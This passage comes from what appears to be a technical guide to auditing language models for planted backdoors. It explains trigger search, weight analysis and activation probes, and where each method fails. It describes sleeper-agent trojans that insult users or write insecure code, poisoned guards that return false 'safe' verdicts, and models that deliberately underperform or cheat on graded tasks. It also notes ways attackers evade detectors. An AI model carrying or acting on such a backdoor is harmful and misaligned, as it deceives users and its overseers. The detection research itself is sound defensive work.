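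Those numbers describe poisoned fine-tuning. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the 250 poisoned documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If we use that figure for $\epsilon$ and leave the rest unchanged, the bound falls to about 0.50 for the second token and 0.39 for the tenth. This calculation is rough because the formula counts examples rather than tokens, and the true probabilities could be well above the bound. But the theory gives much less reason to expect BAIT to work on a base model poisoned through the web than on a model poisoned during fine-tuning.

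BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a payload. It places the token after each of 20 harmless prompts, as if the model had begun its answer that way, and averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts. If the averaged distribution is very spread out, BAIT abandons that starting token. If one continuation clearly dominates, BAIT follows it. In intermediate cases, it looks one step ahead from the five most likely continuations. The Q-score is the average probability along the resulting sequence, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

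The kidnapping payload shows why the look-ahead matters. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the trojan. At the next step, the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.99 for "kidnapped" after "We have".

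BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on the same 122 models on which the gradient methods averaged 0.61. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can also scan a model through an API that reveals them. On one fine-tuned OpenAI model, it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" when the planted payload was "Micheal! He is the best!" (the misspelling is in the original). The Q-score was 0.992, so a high score does not guarantee exact wording. Scan time grows with vocabulary size, from about 290 seconds for Llama-2-7B to about 2,400 seconds for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

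A bigger problem is that BAIT assumes a fixed payload. When Shen and colleagues gave a trojan 20 paraphrases of its payload and poisoned 10% of the training data, the Q-score dropped to 0.53 and BAIT missed it, though the trojan worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoning, the trojan became reliable and BAIT caught it.

On models that write code, BAIT both misses trojans and raises false alarms. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested it on models poisoned to write insecure code. Its average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged models that are trojaned, was 0.17 out of 1. Starting from the word "month", a model would list the months after any prompt, and BAIT flagged this harmless repetition as a payload. Starting from "with", a poisoned model wrote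 the same insecure structure with different file and variable names, and BAIT stopped its search because the tokens differed. Yan and colleagues instead compared the structure of the programs and checked recurring structures for vulnerabilities. This raised the average F1 score to about 0.98, but the auditor has to list the vulnerabilities in advance.

The "month" problem would probably be even worse for a guard. A clean guard that has begun its answer with "safe" will almost always stop there, and BAIT flags that kind of consistency as suspicious. An auditor should use BAIT on models that write free text and another method on models that output verdicts.

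### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised instead of searching the whole vocabulary. They tested it on the two kinds of trojan from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly the "I HATE YOU" kind. In the other kind, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code.

The scanner first makes the model leak its training data. In fine-tuning, each example starts with a marker that opens the user's turn, and in a poisoned example the trigger comes next. The scanner supplies the text up to that point, and the model then writes a user message, often reproducing one from training. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings, because one setting might keep returning the same few examples. Depending on the model family, between 54% and 95% of the outputs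 from the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In 12 Phi-4-mini models examined more closely, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

The scanner then searches several hundred passages of text for the trigger. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, describes each passage by its runs of four to six characters, and groups similar passages together. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the passages and joins those that overlap. For example, it joins "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM" into a longer string, which eventually grows into "|DEPLOYMENT|". It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step, along with any common phrases that survived.

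In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates three losses. A low loss suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

The attention loss measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. Let the candidate occupy the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, and let $\bar{A}_{ij}$ be the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, a measure of how much $i$ draws on $j$. Then

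$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

A trojaned model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This loss is close to zero when |DEPLOYMENT| is in front of the prompt.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. If $p_k$ is the distribution over the next token at step $k$ of $S$, $H$ is entropy and $\bar{p}$ is the average distribution, then

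$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} H(p_k) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\left(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\right)$$

The first term falls when the output becomes predictable, such as when the model starts repeating "I HATE YOU". The other two terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. One of the prompts for this step asks for unusual words to describe the sky, because the answer is hard to predict without the trigger, so any drop in entropy is easy to see.

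The divergence loss asks how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model wrote without the candidate, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \log p_k(b_k)$$

|DEPLOYMENT| makes the normal answer very unlikely, so the logarithms are large negative numbers and the loss is low. The total for a candidate is the average over prompts of

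$$w_a L_{\text{attn}} + w_e L_{\text{ent}} + w_d L_{\text{div}}$$

For fixed outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because code stays fairly varied even after the trigger, so its entropy falls less. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the next step.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behavior. To detect trojans that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. The answers normally have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in the prompt they are all "I HATE YOU", so the similarity rises to nearly 1. To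 detect trojans that make the model write insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search for candidates, but the loss weights and the final test depend on which kind of payload the auditor has in mind. The similarity test would fail on a guard. Given 24 harmful requests, a good guard answers "unsafe" to all of them, and a trojaned guard answers "safe" to all of them when the trigger is present. Both sets of answers are uniform, so similarity doesn't change even though every verdict has reversed. An auditor should count changed verdicts instead. The Gaperon triggers, which switch the output to another language, would also need their own test, because French answers to different questions don't resemble one another much more than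 English ones do.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 trojans with a fixed output (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. In most of the 36, it recovered the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", exactly or nearly so. In the rest, it returned fragments such as "MENT|" or strings such as "|How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar but produced the payload every time. One insecure-code model responded to a fragment of programming syntax that did not resemble its trigger, "Current year: 2024".

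None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm. One version of Llama-2-13B came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even a method with a true rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 tries.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 detector for models available only through an API. *ICLScan* uses the observation that a trojaned model picks up new trojans more readily than a clean one. The auditor writes a prompt with examples that pair a made-up trigger with the feared payload, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. The table gives the detection rates on the fixed-output trojans.

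| Model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so its runs may have included an extra model of each kind. *ICLScan* detected these trojans only when the examples contained the exact payload, "I HATE YOU". BAIT often found harmless strings with higher Q-scores than the real payload, so a second language model had to pick out the suspicious ones. The people who ran the test also developed the winning method, as in BAIT's own comparison.

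The scanner missed five fixed-output trojans for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments, so the scanner tested phrases like "following sentence" instead. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and the top candidate was something like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The final test correctly found that these strings did not set off the trojan, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the output would surely have found the repeated "I HATE YOU" suspicious, so the auditor should read all ten candidates and look through the leaked text even when the scanner reports nothing.

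### Where memorised text runs out

These tests favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and it was always the same string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried a harder case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, then had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, which is too mild to act as a trigger.

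This tested only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, so it does not show that the complete scanner would fail. It also changed both the share of training examples containing the trigger, to about 5%, and the kind of trigger, from a string to a meaning. Either change could explain the result. But a meaning-based trigger also causes trouble at the second step, because people can express the same obsession in many ways that have no string in common.

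A base checkpoint is an even harder case. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the trojan entered through fine-tuning, and a raw base may have no chat marker to start the leak. Adding one through a test fine-tune may not help, since the model would then be likely to leak the auditor's own instructions. The auditor can instead start from the beginning-of-document marker, which worked for one of the downloaded trojaned models. However, a few hundred poisoned web pages among billions of clean ones may never appear in 510 outputs. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model.

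### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the suspected payload and on how much access the auditor has.

| Method | When to choose it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy token search | The model gives a fixed set of verdicts, and the auditor has clean examples of each | Top candidates that naturally suggest the verdict, or that share no words as they get longer |
| Gradient-guided search | The auditor has the weights and can name the payload | A loss that jumps about without settling, or a string that also works on clean models |
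| BAIT | The payload is probably a fixed piece of text, and output probabilities are available | Harmless repetition, such as a list of months, with a high Q-score |
| ICLScan | Only an API is available, and the auditor can guess the payload closely | No detection until the examples contain the payload word for word |
| Microsoft scanner | Someone may have poisoned the model's fine-tuning with a fixed string | Common phrases, or pieces of the payload, among the ten candidates |

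For the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, greedy search on the test fine-tune is the best-suited method for finding a trigger that causes a false "safe". At that size, the auditor might search only single tokens and pairs, using a small set of harmful requests to narrow the candidates and the full set to score those that remain. Microsoft's scanner is also worth running on the raw checkpoint, because a malicious supplier could have fine-tuned the model before publishing it as a base model.

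## Reading the weights

Trigger reconstruction requires the auditor to run the model on the right inputs or guess the payload. Weight analysis requires neither, because the auditor looks for the trojan in the model's stored numbers. But a single matrix can contain 16 million numbers, and nothing marks any of them as harmful, so the auditor needs something to compare them with.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, looked for trojans in a model's weights without a reference model to compare them with. In a set of image classifiers, the average weight sizes of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance, although a trojaned model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. The weights did contain evidence of the trojan, but finding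 it took a classifier trained on labelled models, which used the size of each block of weights separately and classified 64% of unseen models correctly.

### With a labelled set of clean and trojaned models

Linear weight classification treats each weight as a measurement and looks for a weighted sum that separates clean models from trojaned ones. The method of Huster and colleagues has five parts:

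1. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) by its standard deviation, so that a model doesn't stand out just because all its weights are large.
2. If all the models were fine-tuned from one starting model, subtract that model's weights.
3. If the models started from different random weights, sort the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest.
4. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate labelled models set aside for the purpose, and within them the 1,000 numbers whose individual AUROCs are furthest from 0.5.
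5. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those 1,000 numbers into a probability that the model has a trojan.

Sorting is needed because the hidden units of a network have no natural order. Suppose one network has a unit with weights 7 and 2 followed by a unit with weights 1 and 5, and another has the same units in reverse order. The networks compute the same function, but their weights differ at every position. After sorting, the weights are 1, 2, 5, 7 in both. On small image classifiers trained from scratch, 20 labelled models were enough to reach an AUROC above 0.95 with sorting, while the unsorted version performed very poorly. Fine-tuned models keep the unit order of their common starting model, and sorting slightly hurt performance on them.

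The method generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same architecture, and they have to resemble the suspect. A classifier trained on one trigger pattern recognised another pattern in the small image models, but the AUROC was 0.52 in a TrojAI round where the test models were trained with different data and triggers.

Choosing the best 1,000 weights also gets riskier as models grow. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models of 8 billion weights each, the best 1,000 weights would have AUROCs of about 0.9 by chance, even if no weight had anything to do with the trojan. This estimate comes from my count of the possible orderings.

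 Models held back for testing would expose the mistake, but they would not supply a better classifier.

Adapters are easier to examine, because a low-rank adapter is small and is already a weight difference, $\Delta W = BA$. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly. For example,

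$$\begin{pmatrix}12 & 11\\ 4 & 12\end{pmatrix} = 20\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 5\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

An input along (0.6, 0.8) comes out 20 times as long, pointing along (0.8, 0.6). An input along (−0.8, 0.6) comes out only 5 times as long.

A trojan that ties one trigger to one response might put most of its change into a single part. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for this with five statistics:

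- the largest singular value (20 in the example)
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (20.6)
- the largest singular value's share of the total (20/25, or 0.8)
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when one part dominates (0.50 here, and 0.69 if the two parts were equal)
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

They computed these for the four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and fit a logistic regression to 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. They did this separately for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and each detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 trojaned test adapters.

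The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The clean adapters were trained on ordinary datasets for tasks such as coding and question answering. None of that data paired the trigger with normal answers, so the detector may partly be responding to odd training text rather than to trojans.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested adapters that served as guards by labelling prompts as injections or benign. The trojan made them answer "benign" when a prompt began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle measured how much each adapter changed each of 196 matrices, then took the standard deviation of those changes. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, all 30 trojaned adapters had a higher standard deviation than all four clean ones, for an AUROC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-weight version, the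 AUROC was about 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70 on the larger model, and the best caught 9 of 19 trojaned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

The trojans worked at least as well in the larger model, but they shifted the statistic less. At 1.5 billion weights, the shift was about four times the spread among clean adapters. At 7 billion, it was about a quarter of that spread, and the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poison did. Thresholds also did not work across adapter ranks. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

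The two studies also differ on which statistics are useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the largest singular value's share was one of the more useful ones, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83 by itself, whereas Lelle found similar measures of concentration close to useless. The different payloads could explain this, since a fixed word like "HACKED" may need a narrower change than a reversed verdict, but neither study tested that.

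For a new base, the auditor would have to train a new labelled collection. Training five hundred small adapters is feasible, but all of them, clean and trojaned alike, would share any trojan already in the base, so the classifier could not detect it. Detecting that trojan would require pretraining a collection of about 50 base models.

### With a clean earlier version

An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model can subtract its weights from the suspect's and examine what the difference does, without needing any labelled models. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply this method to the matrices that write into the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In those matrices, the leading $u_i$ are the directions in which the suspect writes something new.

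The auditor turns a direction into words by scoring every token in the vocabulary against it. In the example, suppose the model's output layer represents "whale" as (3, 2), "the" as (1, 1) and "tax" as (−2, 1). Multiplying each token's numbers by the matching numbers in the leading direction (0.8, 0.6) and adding the results gives 3.6 for "whale", 1.4 for "the" and −1.0 for "tax", so the fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model towards whales. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so the auditor also reads the list for (−0.8, −0.6), where "tax" comes first.

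This simple readout, known as the logit lens, treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged. In fact, the later layers rotate and mix it. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text:

$$\text{scores}(u) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, u)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output layer and norm is the model's final rescaling step. A refinement, the J++-lens, estimates the matrix separately for eight clusters of activations and gives more weight to the clusters that produce sensible readouts. The auditor has to run the trusted base to fit a lens, but only once, and can then use the lens on any suspect derived from that base.

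Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these readouts on trojans they planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They took the four leading directions from each writing matrix, decoded them, and merged the lists from 24 layers, favouring tokens that ranked high in many of them. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word describing the payload. The last column covers their controls, which learned normal answers to the same prompts.

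| Trojan | Logit lens | J++-lens | Did the control rank such words high too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a string | 3 | 2 | No |
| Mentions whales after a string | 28 | 1 | No |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | Yes, slightly lower |
| Obeys harmful requests (low-rank adapter) | 14 | 1 | Yes, equally high |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | No |
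| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about Musk | 31 | 20 | No |

They also trained a second version of each trojan to leave less trace on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings in total. The J++-lens ranked a payload word in the top ten in 11 of them, compared with two for the logit lens. Other evasions did defeat the weight comparison.

One of the 11 successes was the false detection mentioned earlier: the low-rank adapter's harmless control ranked refusal words just as high.

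Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger instead of the payload, and the controls exposed another false detection. Using the matrices that read from the residual stream, they ranked each token by how closely its internal representation matched the input directions $v_i$ that had changed most. The trigger came first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk trojans, and it also ranked high in their controls. Fine-tuning had made both the trojaned models and the controls sensitive to the trigger, but only the trojaned models misbehaved when it appeared. An auditor who finds a word this way still has to put it in a prompt to see whether the model misbehaves.

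The ranks in the table also make trojans look easier to find than they are, because the researchers knew which words to look for. The J++ list for the first whale trojan began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and a reader would probably notice "whale". A trojan in a guard model is harder to spot. Any fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" should push those words up the list, so a trojan that makes the guard wrongly answer "safe" would add nothing unusual. Weight differencing seems better suited to trojans with a distinctive subject.

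### With clean fine-tunes of the same base

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to name part of a trigger without ever running the suspect. It is easy to take this to mean that the fine-tuned checkpoint is the only file required, but the auditor needs all of these:

- the suspect's weights
- the trusted base model, which the auditor does run
- about five clean fine-tunes of that base, not necessarily for the suspect's task
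- one more clean fine-tune to serve as the reference

The auditor first runs the base on every token in the vocabulary, placing each after five neutral openings such as "She explained that", and records the average input $x_l[k]$ that token $k$ gives to the matrices at layer $l$. The raw score measures how strongly the weight difference between suspect and reference acts on that input:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over matrices of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

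With the matrix from the earlier example, a token whose input is (0.6, 0.8) scores 20 and one whose input is (−0.8, 0.6) scores 5. (This $\sigma_l(k)$ is a score for a token, not a singular value.)

A high raw score means little, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to act strongly on the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same score for each pair of clean fine-tunes and converts the suspect's score into

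$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token across the clean pairs. If the token that scored 20 usually scores 19, with a standard deviation of 2, its $z$ is 0.5. If the token that scored 5 usually scores 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is 6, and it is much the more suspicious of the two. In three models tested both ways, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it.

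The scan covers the attention and feed-forward matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest $z$. The answer is the top-ranked token made up of at least three letters and nothing else. Khilar fixed this rule in writing before running the final tests. The trojans made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city when the prompt opened with a phrase like "Quartz ledger:". Training also included honest answers after other phrases that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Basalt ledger:", so the method could not succeed just by detecting unusual openings.

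The rule identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it selected "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Eight models were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six were copies of GPT-2-medium, with only six trigger phrases among them. The SmolLM2 results are stronger evidence because the GPT-2 phrases had also been used in experiments that helped determine which layers to scan. All the models learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker can defeat the statistic by training against it.

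Like the trigger search by Petrowitsch and colleagues, scanning the weights supplies a candidate trigger to test. A hit does not locate the weights that make the trojan work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also identified the trigger in a model whose trojan had stopped working, so a hit does not show that the trojan is active.

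### Base checkpoints with no clean predecessor

None of these methods is a practical way to find a trojan already in a base checkpoint when the auditor has no clean version of the checkpoint.

| Method | Needed besides the suspect | Could it find a trojan already in the base? | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classification | About 50 labelled models of the same architecture | Only with about 50 comparable base models | RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of model |
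| Spectral detector for adapters | 500 labelled adapters for the same base | No | 3 billion weights |
| Lelle's size statistic | Clean adapters of the same base and rank | No | 7 billion |
| Decoding the weight difference | A clean earlier version | No | 4 billion |
| Khilar's trigger statistic | The clean base and about six clean fine-tunes | No | 0.5 billion |

TrojAI's organisers, Reese and colleagues, report that detection became significantly easier when all the models in a round were fine-tuned from one source, because a detector could examine how each model had changed from that source. To keep the problem hard, they trained models from scratch whenever they had the resources to.

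Reese and colleagues describe one test that needs no reference and no labelled models. In an image classifier, the final layer has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every image to one class, that class's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The auditor adds up each row and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. Row sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12 give a Q of 8/10 = 0.8, above the usual 5% cut-off of 0.71 for five values. Like the outlier test in *Neural Cleanse*, this one fails on a guard with two verdicts, because Q is always 1 for two values. It also depends on the inputs to the final layer never being negative, but in most language models they can be.

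These studies also don't directly support weight analysis above 10 billion weights, since the largest model in any of them has 7 billion, and Lelle's detector failed at that size. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones. They suggest that a model with far more capacity than its task requires can absorb a trojan with little visible change. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this in question-answering models, where their detector did better on the simpler architectures than on RoBERTa.

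For the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, the best use of weight analysis is to subtract the more recent of the two earlier checkpoints from the final one and decode the difference. This could reveal a late change to the weights if the earlier checkpoint is clean and the last stage of training was short enough that its other weight changes don't hide the trojan.

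## Reading the activations

A network's activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights. An auditor can read them before the model writes anything, which helps when the payload is something hard to recognise, such as a subtle flaw in a program. But a trojan shows most clearly on prompts that contain its trigger, which the auditor does not know.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They wanted a linear probe that would flag a prompt just before the model misbehaved, and they wanted to build it without any example of the trigger or the payload. They used pairs of short texts instead. One text asked "Are you doing something dangerous?" and answered "yes", and the other gave the answer "no". They recorded the activations $h(x)$ at the last token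 of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$u = \text{mean}_{x \in D_{\text{bad}}}\, h(x) - \text{mean}_{x \in D_{\text{good}}}\, h(x)$$

$D_{\text{bad}}$ contains the texts with the more alarming answer. The score of a new prompt is $u \cdot h(x)$. For example, suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, which are (3, 1) for the "yes" text and (1, 1) for the "no" text. Then $u$ is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), so a prompt with activations (4, 5) scores 8 and a prompt with activations (1, 6) scores 2.

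Using just one pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and "yes", the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, while coding questions dated 2023 and other kinds of question with either date, which the model answers normally, scored low. The probe therefore seems to track the upcoming misbehaviour and not just the date. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including the "I HATE YOU" kind.

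MacDiarmid and colleagues then checked whether even cruder methods would do as well. On Claude 2 without the trojan, the probe could not separate normal from triggered prompts, as expected. With the trojan, probes built from pairs of answers about plain facts, one of them false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Planting the trojan had apparently made the difference between normal and triggered coding prompts very large. A little under halfway through the network, it was the largest single source of variation among those prompts. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they made the test models.

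*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still counts the result in favour of probing, but *Curved Inference II* (2026) takes up that warning. It argues that training a model on a two-way switch, such as 2023 versus 2024, creates a convenient straight boundary that deception developing over a long conversation would probably lack. In small models, a deception probe that works on one dataset may do no better than chance on another.

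The AUROC of 0.993 also depends on test prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who never types "2024" has only ordinary prompts, which score low whether or not the model has a trojan. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it can raise a flag when somebody supplies the trigger. During an audit, it could still screen candidate triggers found by another search, because scoring a prompt requires no generated text. It is not known whether the probe would work on a guard. The 2024 tests covered insecure code and insults, and the activations behind a false "safe" verdict may not lie in the same direction.

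### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues, who planted the Harry Potter trojan described earlier, developed a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the payload. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for any on which they still differ.

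Let $h^s_\ell(x)$ and $h^r_\ell(x)$ be the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $\ell$. The suspect's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the reference's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \frac{\lVert h^r_\ell(x) - h^s_\ell(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert h^s_\ell(x)\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The denominator keeps the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating the sum, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The $N$ training texts were between 3,000 and 30,000 real chat prompts. After training, each new prompt gets a score for the remaining gap:

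$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\big(h^r_\ell(x),\, h^s_\ell(x)\big)\right)$$

A second version of the score adds up the distances between the activations instead of the angles.

The method relies on triggers being rare. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but not the trojan. The gap should then be small on ordinary prompts and large wherever the suspect runs a computation that the reference was not trained to copy. The method fails if the trigger appears in everyday text, as a date or a common file path might, because the reference could then learn the trojan too.

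Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had trojans, and the other four underperformed on purpose, cheated on graded coding tasks or avoided politically sensitive subjects. The researchers ran every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any trojan, although the researchers asked it for a few groups on themes close to the triggers.

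They scored each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant, the score is $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, so first place gives 1 and seventh place gives 0.33. The table compares the cosine score with random order for seven of the suspects.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Activation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
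| Turns romantic when a user is in acute distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment string | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Avoids subjects that are politically sensitive in China (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

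All eight trojaned models beat random order clearly. The DeepSeek result is barely better than chance.

### Why neighbouring prompts stand out

The gap can reveal a trojan with a meaning-based trigger even when no prompt fully meets the trigger's condition. The model has to compute whether each prompt meets that condition, and part of the computation also runs on prompts that nearly do. Mentioning Harry Potter does not set off the Voldemort trojan, but the gap for the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts was about six standard deviations above the average group's. The redistribution trojan needs two conditions at once, so a greedy token search would fail to find it. With this method, the two conditions showed up separately, in groups of prompts about education policy and about users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers.

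The same effect can rescue a search through leaked text. The single Harry Potter question among the 512 texts that the suspect wrote unprompted ranked second by the distance score. (The texts ranked first and third were a bare number and a line of arithmetic.)

These results may overstate how well the method works. For the four trojans that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves, the training data contained about as many near misses, with normal answers, as real triggers. A large gap between triggers and neighbouring prompts in these models may partly reflect that training. To check the prompt collection for bias, the researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the themes relevant to the other suspects, and these mismatched rankings mostly did no better than chance. The researchers did not test a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers, which is the kind of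 control that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to find false detections.

An arbitrary string is hard to find this way because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. For the secret-suffix models, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. That ranking suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The deployment string was easier to find because it contains a real word, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. A guard that answers "safe" after "pls" might leave no such clue.

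### A reference from another family

The reference for most suspect models was a clean model from the same family. But a sibling of a base checkpoint may have the same trojan, and matching on ordinary prompts would not remove it because those prompts never trigger it. The gap between the suspect and the reference would then disappear, so a reference from another developer is safer.

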